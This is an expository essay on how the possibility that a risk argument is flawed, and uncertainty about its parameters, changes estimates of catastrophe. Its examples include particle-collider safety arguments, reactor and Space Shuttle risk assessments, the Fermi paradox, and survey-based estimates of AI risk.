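Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is unsound, and lowers it if the catastrophe is less likely. Almost any other value is higher than a calculated probability of one in a billion, and lower than the probability of a catastrophe argued to be nearly certain.

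### Theories, models and calculations

Retractions give a rough idea of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study in which biomedical journals had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some of those retractions were for misconduct, but many papers with serious errors are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on how often papers are seriously wrong.

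To judge a particular argument, they divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory could be Newton's law of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include, along with their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculation works out where the asteroid will go. A theory or model only has to be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then

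P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is adequate and *C* that the calculation is correct. The last factor has no condition because people are about as likely to slip in their arithmetic whether or not the theory is right. If the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 2 per cent chance of failing.

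Nobody has good statistics on calculation errors in risk assessment, so Ord and colleagues use hospitals as a comparison. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time, but Ord and colleagues doubt they are many orders of magnitude more accurate, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results.

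Those rates include many harmless slips. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying, and few would have changed a paper's conclusion. The chance that an argument contains a mistake can therefore be much higher than the chance that it fails.

Models can be badly wrong even when experts know that the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but they had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

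Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of theory failure. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Checking his arithmetic again would not have helped, because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also produces heat.

### The collider and the strangelet

Ord and colleagues apply this analysis to particle colliders, including the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashed gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people feared it would produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it consumed the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the alarm about strangelets seems to have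 started with a physicist who was trying to calm fears about black holes.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory, concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" such disasters. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used astronomical observations to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

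Fast particles called cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and it is still there. But Dar and colleagues saw a gap in this reassuring argument. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, any strangelet it makes will fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision. RHIC's beams met head-on, so a strangelet made there might have been slow enough to survive. They therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. If *p* is the probability that one such collision makes a slow strangelet, their argument goes roughly as follows:

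1. Over ten billion years, the collisions would have left an average of about 10<sup>16</sup> × *p* strangelets in the gas that forms a star like the Sun.
2. A strangelet would make its star explode. In a galaxy with 25 billion stars, about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × *p* of them would explode each year.
3. A galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again, or 0.0025 a year.
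4. So *p* must be below 10<sup>−19</sup>. At 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, RHIC's annual risk of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 2 in a billion.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) stresses that this is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true risk is zero if physicists' current understanding is right.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the full argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there is about a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one does. The second term of the formula would then exceed 2 in a billion unless P(X | not A) were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

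This overstates the problem a little, because Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values throughout, and many errors would have changed the limit only slightly. If they had underestimated the supernova rate by half, the limit would double. Errors that make the limit worthless are more worrying, and Kent (2000) found a possible one in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, one made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth, but almost all of those made in space would decay before they reached a star. The lack of extra supernovae would then be no evidence of safety.

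A reader who accepted this loophole would still need a reason to expect a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and collisions like RHIC's would have to make them. Physicists had separate theoretical arguments against all three. If the reader gives each condition a conditional probability of 1 in 100, P(X | not A) is at most one in a million, and the correction adds at most 3 in a billion. At 1 in 10 each, the correction could add 3 in a million. So estimating P(X | not A) can bring back all the difficulties of multiplying stages.

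Physicists also made mistakes in describing the results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. As Kent points out, their limit does not imply this. If the risk were at the limit, there would be a 63 per cent chance of a disaster during that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a claim dropped after Kent criticised it. Kent himself overstated one of the review's limits by a factor of two, and corrected the figure twelve years later, in 2015, after a reader queried it.

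### A flaw in the argument from survival

Brookhaven's physicists had also considered *vacuum decay*, in which a collision would push empty space into a different state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Cosmic rays have collided at much higher energies than RHIC's without setting this off. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected to taking reassurance from this, using reasoning similar to the anthropic-shadow argument. Even if vacuum decay usually destroyed a region within 10,000 years, anyone alive to check would be in a region that had escaped by luck.

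If Thomas's reply to that argument is right, our survival is better evidence than Tegmark and Bostrom allowed. Astronomers can also see that other planets and stars have survived, so the objection matters less for strangelets than for vacuum decay, which nobody could see before it arrived.

Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a fix based on when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they inferred that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's figure that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as an accelerator to cause such a catastrophe, they put the accelerator's annual risk below one in a trillion.

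The repair may be flawed too. Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that it contains a "fundamental error". If planets face a constant risk of destruction after they form, an early planet and a late one are equally likely to survive long enough to produce observers, so we cannot infer the risk from the Earth's age. The inference works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay seems to meet that condition, but asteroids and strangelets do not. Kent also points out that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion even if the rest of the argument were right.

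RHIC had already been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection. Five years without a disaster was almost no evidence for or against the objection, since even a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would probably not have caused one in that time.

### Several arguments for the same conclusion

The chance that an argument for safety is flawed can never reach zero, but having several independent arguments can reduce the chance that all of them fail. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

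Ord and colleagues' main test case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create tiny black holes, and the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to worry. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or others like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

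This case fails only if all three arguments fail, but arguments that look separate may share an assumption. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that physicists have misunderstood something on which all three depend, there is at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three fail, however unlikely their other flaws are. On strangelets, Kent warns that the theoretical arguments and the astronomical limits are not independent, because physicists need theory to interpret the astronomy.

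Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report should settle the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the second term of the formula would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

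They recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can, that another play devil's advocate by trying to show that the experiment is dangerous, and that each team criticise the other. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and, where possible, testing the model on smaller, more common accidents. Kent wrote his 2000 paper as a devil's advocate, and it usefully identifies specific loopholes that other physicists can try to close.

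### Guesses, pencils and lotteries

The most serious problem with the formula is that P(X | not A) is a guess. The table shows how much this guess matters when the calculated risk is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if P(X given a flaw) is 1 in 10 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
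| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million |

The highest answer is about 900,000 times the lowest. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to find accurate values, but argue that even crude ones are enough to change how people should read a very low estimate. That seems right, but it means the formula is better for exposing unjustified confidence than for producing a new estimate. A reader can at least ask what probability she would have given if she had never seen the argument. That probability may still be very low, because a failed proof of safety doesn't prove danger.

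Another objection is that the reasoning seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This works as a guide to action, but the risks cancel less exactly for a collider. People have described a specific way a collider might cause a disaster, while the ways it might prevent one, perhaps through a later discovery, are much vaguer.

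Lotteries show that some tiny probabilities are trustworthy. A flaw in the argument for a lottery probability hardly changes a typical ticket's chance of winning. Suppose somebody may have rigged a draw with ten million tickets. As long as there is still one winner, the tickets' chances still average 1 in ten million, so a buyer with no reason to think the rigging favours her should still put her chance at roughly that figure. For a catastrophe, no such symmetry keeps P(X | not A) low.

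Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to itself. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take such calculations at face value, a reader should put 90 per cent of her weight on the original figure of one in a billion and 10 per cent on one in a million. The result is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original figure.

### When the correction matters

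The correction is large only if P(not A) × P(X | not A), the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the risk if it does, is large compared with the original estimate. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent is hardly affected. If there is a 20 per cent chance that his argument fails, and the risk in that case is 10 per cent, the overall risk is 6 per cent.

Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million is much more fragile. If he gave only a 10 per cent chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and used Carlsmith's 5 per cent for that case, his total would rise to 0.5 per cent, which is 25,000 times as high. He could argue that Carlsmith's figure is much too high even if his own reasoning fails, but he would need to be extremely sure of that to keep his total near 1 in 5 million.

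Allowing for a mistaken argument also lowers high estimates. If Soares gave a 20 per cent chance that his argument for 77 per cent was wrong, and also used 5 per cent as the chance of catastrophe if it was, his estimate would fall to 63 per cent. It would change by a much smaller factor than a very low estimate would, because it started much closer to the middle of the scale.

For arguments about future technology, a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure would be far too generous. Physicists can test most of the theory behind a collider. Nobody can yet test a theory of how societies will respond to AI systems more capable than people, so a failure rate of tens of per cent is more plausible. (How to treat doubtful values *inside* a model that is otherwise sound is a separate problem.)

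### Reactors

Engineers have calculated small accident probabilities for decades, and some of the systems they assessed have since had accidents. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each sequence from data on pumps, valves and operators, and add these probabilities.

Earlier estimates relied on opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report, based partly on a poll of experts, that put the probability of a severe reactor accident at around one in a million a year. The US government admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 replaced such guesses with fault trees and data. It put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

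The operating record at the time was too short to test that number. American power reactors of the types studied had run for a total of about 200 years without melting any fuel, according to the study's summary, reprinted in CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*. By the 3/*n* rule, that record ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared the estimate with what happened next. They counted three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. The table also gives the count with Fukushima's three melted cores as separate events.

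| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Melted cores | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times |
| Accidents from risks the study had covered | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

The factor of ten is probably too high, because it uses a period that ends soon after the second accident. The factor of four is uncertain too. With only three accidents, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. If that estimate was right, there was still a 4 per cent chance of three or more accidents. The study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet one of a very different design. The record suggests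 that the estimate was too low, but doesn't prove it.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than the ratio. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the core melt at Three Mile Island mainly to poor control room instruments, which the study had not allowed for when it estimated the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind analysts did not then model. Only Fukushima came from a type of risk analysts already knew about, and the rate of accidents from such risks is close to the study's figure. The arithmetic may therefore have been about right for the accidents the analysts had imagined. According to a history published by the NRC, fault trees likewise gave realistic numbers only if engineers had enough data and could think of the many ways a core might melt.

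### Failures with a common cause

Reactors have backup systems, so the chance of losing all of them at once is crucial. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But a single flood, batch of bad fuel or maintenance mistake could disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

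A simple model assumes that a share β of each generator's failures comes from causes that disable every generator. If each fails with probability *p*, the chance of losing both is

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]<sup>2</sup>.

If *p* is 1 in 100 and β is 10 per cent, the chance that both generators fail is about 1 in 930, eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding a third generator would lower the independent figure to 1 in a million, but the true figure only to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared causes would still disable all three. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Because the three core meltdowns shared these causes, it makes sense to count them as one accident.

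The 1975 study has an appendix on this problem. But NUREG-1150, the NRC's later study of five American plants, notes that engineers had since come to recognise common-cause failures and links between systems better than they did in 1975. It also advises caution about any calculated core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the method still has uncertainties. That warning came from analysts with decades of component data, and it should worry anyone who claims to have calculated a one in a million chance of extinction.

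### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed far more about the Space Shuttle than nuclear experts did about reactors. Before the *Challenger* disaster of January 1986, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman examined these estimates in an appendix to the Presidential Commission's *Report on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). A NASA document had described the probability of success as "necessarily" very close to 1 because the Shuttle carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

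The Shuttle flew 135 times. *Challenger* broke up during launch on the 25th flight, and *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The table shows the probability of at least two losses under several estimates of the risk per flight, assuming the risk was the same on every flight.

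| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Origin of the estimate | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Managers before *Challenger* | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Consultants' judgement, 1982 | 0.009% to 0.8% |
| 1 in 35 | Analysis using more data, 1983 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | Engineers before *Challenger* | 39% |
| 1 in 78 | Study just after *Challenger* | 52% |
| 1 in 131 | Limited risk assessment, 1995 | 28% |
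| 1 in 234 | Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 11% |

The estimates of 1982, 1983, 1995 and 1998 come from a longer version of Benjamin and colleagues' paper, and the estimate of 1 in 78 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The newspaper also quotes a NASA director who gave the agency's estimate before *Challenger* as 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 100,000. The losses would have been an extraordinary coincidence if either figure were right, but they are unsurprising if the engineers' figure was right.

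Later analysts concluded that the first flights had been even more dangerous than the engineers thought. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used 30 years of flight experience and NASA's latest risk model to estimate what the risk had been at each stage of the programme. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the estimates were about 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 by the time of *Challenger*. A newspaper report quoted by collectSPACE, a space-history website, gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

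If the newspaper's figures are right, there was only about a 7 per cent chance that the crews of the first 24 flights would all return safely. NASA may have been lucky, or the reconstruction, which is itself a model built by people who knew about both accidents, may somewhat overstate the risk. Either way, the early risk was probably much higher than the average of 1 in 68.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed risk assessment just before the *Challenger* accident would have given a figure about five times too low. They got this by removing from the reconstruction what engineers had learned from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, so their estimate is a careful guess. Engineers already knew about the hazards that caused the accidents: rubber seals could fail in cold weather, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. NASA had underestimated these hazards, partly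 because earlier flights had survived them.

The managers' error was much larger than a factor of five. Their estimate of 1 in 100,000 was about 1,500 times too low compared with the Shuttle's whole record, and 10,000 times too low compared with the reconstructed risk before *Challenger*. The estimate seems to have had little calculation behind it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* explains that NASA mainly ranked possible failures by how bad they would be, and used numerical methods only for the probabilities of individual failures.

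The argument-failure formula would have helped only people who distrusted the managers enough. Suppose an astronaut was 99 per cent sure of the managers' figure and thought that the risk was 1 in 100 if they were wrong. Her estimate would have been about 1 in 9,000, still far too low. If she had given their argument a 50 per cent chance of being sound, her estimate would have been 1 in 200.

### From machines to extinction

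These cases suggest that a careful assessment of a complex system can easily be too low by a factor of four to ten, and that a confident assertion can be wrong by a factor of thousands. But those factors are hard to apply to existential risk, which differs from these cases in several ways.

Engineers can learn from failures. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during its first 25 flights, and dropped significantly only after accidents had shown where the main dangers lay. Similarly, in Benjamin and colleagues' data on 19 launch systems, about 28 per cent of the first few launches failed, compared with 7 per cent of all launches. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and experience have removed many early faults. Humanity could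 not improve in this way if the first failure were an existential catastrophe.

The examples are also a biased sample. People study the Shuttle and the 1975 reactor estimates partly because accidents followed, just as critics remember Silver's forecast because Trump won. If a system has never had a disaster, we can't tell by what factor its risk was underestimated, or whether it was overestimated. Even among rockets, the gap between known and actual risk varied. Early launches of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family failed about ten times as often as known risks implied, whereas there was almost no gap for the American Delta, which used parts already proven on an earlier rocket.

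The direction of the error may also differ. Reactor analysts start with a machine designed not to fail, so what they forget is mostly ways it could fail. Someone estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe can also forget ways people could prevent it or recover from it. Even for reactors, experience had revealed new ways to recover during an accident as well as new ways for one to start, according to the NRC's study of five plants.

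## Distributions in place of single numbers

Reactor analysts can list every way a core might melt and still not know how often a particular valve sticks. This is *parameter uncertainty*, uncertainty about the right value of a number inside a model, and it remains even if the argument as a whole is sound. Carlsmith gave a rough idea of his own by multiplying his low-end numbers and then his high-end ones. The range between the two products doesn't show how plausible the values near either end are. *Monte Carlo simulation* does, and it works as follows:

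1. Give each parameter a distribution, which assigns a probability to each value it might have.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Calculate the result from those values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and keep every result.
5. Read off the mean, the median and a range, such as the middle 90 per cent of the results.

Suppose a catastrophe has three stages, and the estimator thinks that each stage's probability is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. If the three probabilities are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. Their products range from 0.8 per cent to 51 per cent, with a median of 8 per cent and a mean of 12.5 per cent.

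She would also have got 12.5 per cent by using 0.5 for every stage and ignoring the uncertainty. When the parameters are independent and each appears only once, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. That mean is also her probability for the catastrophe. If she imagines 27,000 worlds, 1,000 for each combination, the catastrophe happens in about 3,375 of them, which is 12.5 per cent. The distribution also shows that 16 of the 27 combinations give a lower figure than that, but this doesn't change her probability for the catastrophe.

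Simulation can still change her answer if her original numbers weren't means, or if she chooses the distributions carelessly. Suppose all she knows about a stage is that its probability lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1. If she treats every value in that range as equally likely, the mean is 50 per cent, and six such stages multiply to 1 in 64. If she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, the mean is 14 per cent, and six stages multiply to about 1 in 110,000. Either choice could seem a reasonable way to express her ignorance, yet the answers differ by a factor of about 1,700, so she needs to justify a distribution as carefully as she would a single number.

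### One uncertain number, used several times

The rule about means fails when the same uncertain number enters a calculation more than once. Suppose the three stages all depend on how competent one regulator is, so that their probabilities are all 0.2, all 0.5 or all 0.8. There are now three cases instead of 27, and the mean of their products is

(0.2<sup>3</sup> + 0.5<sup>3</sup> + 0.8<sup>3</sup>) / 3 = 21.5 per cent,

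compared with 12.5 per cent before. In general, the mean of *p*<sup>*n*</sup> is larger than the *n*th power of the mean whenever *p* is uncertain and *n* is at least 2. For *n* = 2 the difference is exactly the variance of *p*. Apostolakis and Kaplan drew attention to this in 1981.

The error can be much larger when the probabilities are small. Suppose an accident happens only if three valves of the same design all fail. An engineer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the design is poor, in which case each valve fails 1 time in 10. Otherwise each fails 1 time in 1,000. Her mean failure probability for a valve is 1.09 per cent, and cubing it gives about 1 in 770,000. The right answer is about 1 in 10,000, because if the design is poor, all three valves fail 1 time in 1,000.

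The engineer's estimates for the three valves are linked because whatever she learned about one valve would apply to the other two, even though the valves don't affect each other. The arithmetic is the same as for the six safeguards in the badly run institution. It is also easy to get wrong in a simulation. A program that draws a separate failure probability for each valve will give 1 in 770,000, however many rounds it runs. It has to draw one probability per round and use it for all three valves.

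This also helps the person who said "fifty-fifty" about twenty stages and ended up at one in a million. If she is unsure about a single probability *p*, which applies to every stage and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the mean of *p*<sup>20</sup> is 1/21, or nearly 5 per cent.

Uncertainty can lower an estimated risk too. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction that is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, and at that rate humanity would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. But the chance is about 90 per cent if the lower figure is right and almost zero if the higher one is, so the overall chance of survival is about 45 per cent. Someone who used the average risk would be almost certain of extinction, when she should put its probability at about 55 per cent.

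### An empty galaxy

The best-known example of this effect concerns extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, since a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations and we see none. People often estimate the number of civilisations with the *Drake equation*, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from using single numbers for factors whose values nobody knows.

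Their toy example has nine factors, which multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number with intelligent life is then 100, and the chance that there are none is

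(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>100,000,000,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−100</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.

When Sandberg and his co-authors drew the nine factors at random and repeated the calculation many times, the galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of cases. With a single number for each factor, an empty galaxy would be practically impossible.

The expected number of inhabited stars is 100 in both calculations, as the rule about means requires, but in the simulation that average comes largely from a few very favourable draws. If all nine factors are near 0.2, the expected number is about 51,000. The median across draws is only about 9, and in roughly a quarter of draws the expected number is below 1, which makes an empty galaxy likely in those cases. Similarly, an even chance of 200 inhabited stars or none gives an average of 100, but finding none would not be surprising. *Where is everybody?*, a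 post by the modelling software company Lumina, connects the example with what Sam Savage calls the "flaw of averages", the mistake of replacing each uncertain quantity with its mean.

The galaxy example is an extreme version of the example of surviving a thousand years, because the calculation in effect uses the same uncertain probability 100 billion times, once for each star. Uncertainty that would not affect the probability of life at one particular star therefore changes the answer for the whole galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

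Real estimates give a similar result. Published figures for the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues split these estimates into their factors, picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the values together and repeated the process. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30 per cent of them were below 1. So even someone who trusts the published literature, which is mostly optimistic, should think there is roughly a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

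This method uses the spread of published guesses to measure ignorance, but that spread will be too narrow if researchers copy each other's assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues therefore also assessed some of the factors directly. They concluded that the rate at which life begins on suitable planets is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude, mostly because nobody knows how complicated the first step was.

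### Sampling the premises about AI

Alex Bates applied the same sampling method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund. The fund, which gave money to reduce such risks, estimated a 15 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence, if built, would get out of control and cause a catastrophe. It said an estimate of 3 per cent would be low enough to change its plans.

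Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question. Bates took the invention of AGI as given and asked separately about the chance that somebody would deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe, a case the fund's question excluded. Forty-two people interested in AI risk answered the survey, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Their average answers to the six questions ranged from 57 to 97 per cent, and the product was 18.7 per cent. When asked directly for the overall probability, they gave an average of 23.2 per cent.

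The simulation then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, it picked a respondent at random for the first question, another for the second and so on, and multiplied the six answers. Slightly more than half of the forecasts were below 3 per cent. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 per cent, less than a tenth of the 18.7 per cent from multiplying the averages.

Bates explains the drop by pointing out that a very low answer lowers the product more than a very high one can raise it. Four stages at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and even a final stage at 100 per cent leaves the total at 1.3 per cent. This correctly explains why the typical forecast is low, but not why the *probability* should be low. For one event with independent parameters, using distributions in place of single numbers should not change the mean.

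### Which average is the probability?

The 1.6 per cent closely approximates the *geometric mean of odds* for the 5,000 forecasts. To find that average exactly, Bates would have had to turn each forecast into odds, multiply all 5,000 together, take the 5,000th root and turn the result back into a probability, but the computer could not do this calculation. The ordinary arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65 per cent, which is six times as high and not very far from the fund's own 15 per cent.

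One critic noticed that the arithmetic mean could be calculated without simulation. The program drew each answer independently, so the mean of the products had to be close to the product of the mean answers, which Bates found was 9.74 per cent. The starting figure of 18.7 per cent was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds, which gives a higher average when many answers are close to 100 per cent. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent therefore combines the effect of uncertainty with the effect of changing the kind of average twice.

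A second critic showed that 1.6 per cent was too low as a credence. In 7.6 per cent of the artificial forecasts, the risk was above 35 per cent. For anyone who takes the distribution at face value, those forecasts alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 per cent, to the overall probability.

The difference matters for decisions, as another example from the discussion shows. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2 per cent or 98 per cent of the time, with equal chances. Your probability of winning is either 1 per cent or 49 per cent, and the mean is 25 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9 per cent. If you gain $80 for winning and pay $20 for losing, the bet is worth $5 on average, but you would turn it down if you thought your chance of winning was 9 per cent. Over many such bets, a person who used the mean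 would end up with more money.

Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds and thought either average was defensible. There are reasonable arguments for using the geometric mean to pool different people's forecasts, but working out what one person should believe given her own uncertainty is a separate task. Bates also said that the argument over averages missed the essay's point, which was that funders should look at the whole distribution and plan for both a low-risk and a high-risk world. That is fair, but it doesn't justify calling 1.6 per cent "the best estimate of the risk", as the essay's summary does.

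### Mixing people who disagree

The other main criticism concerned drawing each answer from a different person. Suppose one person gives 10 per cent to each of six stages and another gives 99 per cent. Their totals are one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. If a program instead picks one of the two at random for each stage, the mean of the products is only 2.6 per cent, because almost every combination includes at least one of the first person's low answers. Picking this way assumes that the first person could be right about stages one, three and four while the second is right about the rest. That is unlikely if they disagree because one of them thinks AI is much more dangerous in general.

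Bates admitted that correlated answers would be a serious problem for the method, but found few strong correlations in the survey. A more direct check is to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the simulation.

| How the six answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different people, mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |

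Mixing people's answers cut the arithmetic mean nearly in half. The same happens with the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers gives a mean of 11.2 per cent, while mixing answers from different reviewers at random gives 5.6 per cent. In both groups, people who gave a high number for one stage tended to give high numbers for others, which roughly doubled the mean.

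The close match between 18.7 and 23.2 per cent, which Bates takes as a sign that people's answers were consistent, is misleading. The 23.2 per cent for the direct question is a geometric mean of odds, so it should be compared with the 2.3 per cent for people's own products, a comparison Bates did not dwell on. By that measure, respondents' direct answers were ten times as high as the answers implied by their stages. Some respondents may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, or may have failed to imagine the earlier stages as true, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

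A few low answers also had a large effect on the headline figure. When Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues had good scientific reasons to take extremely low values seriously, because chemists don't know how hard it is for life to begin. It is less clear that one survey respondent's very low answer is the same kind of evidence.

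### What a range of probabilities can mean

Several readers doubted whether it made sense to talk about the probability of a probability, since an AI catastrophe will either happen or not. Someone who is 40 per cent sure that a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, and 60 per cent sure that the chance is 45 per cent, has a credence of 55 per cent that the candidate will win. On this view, "there is a 51 per cent chance that the risk is below 3 per cent" adds nothing to a single overall probability of catastrophe.

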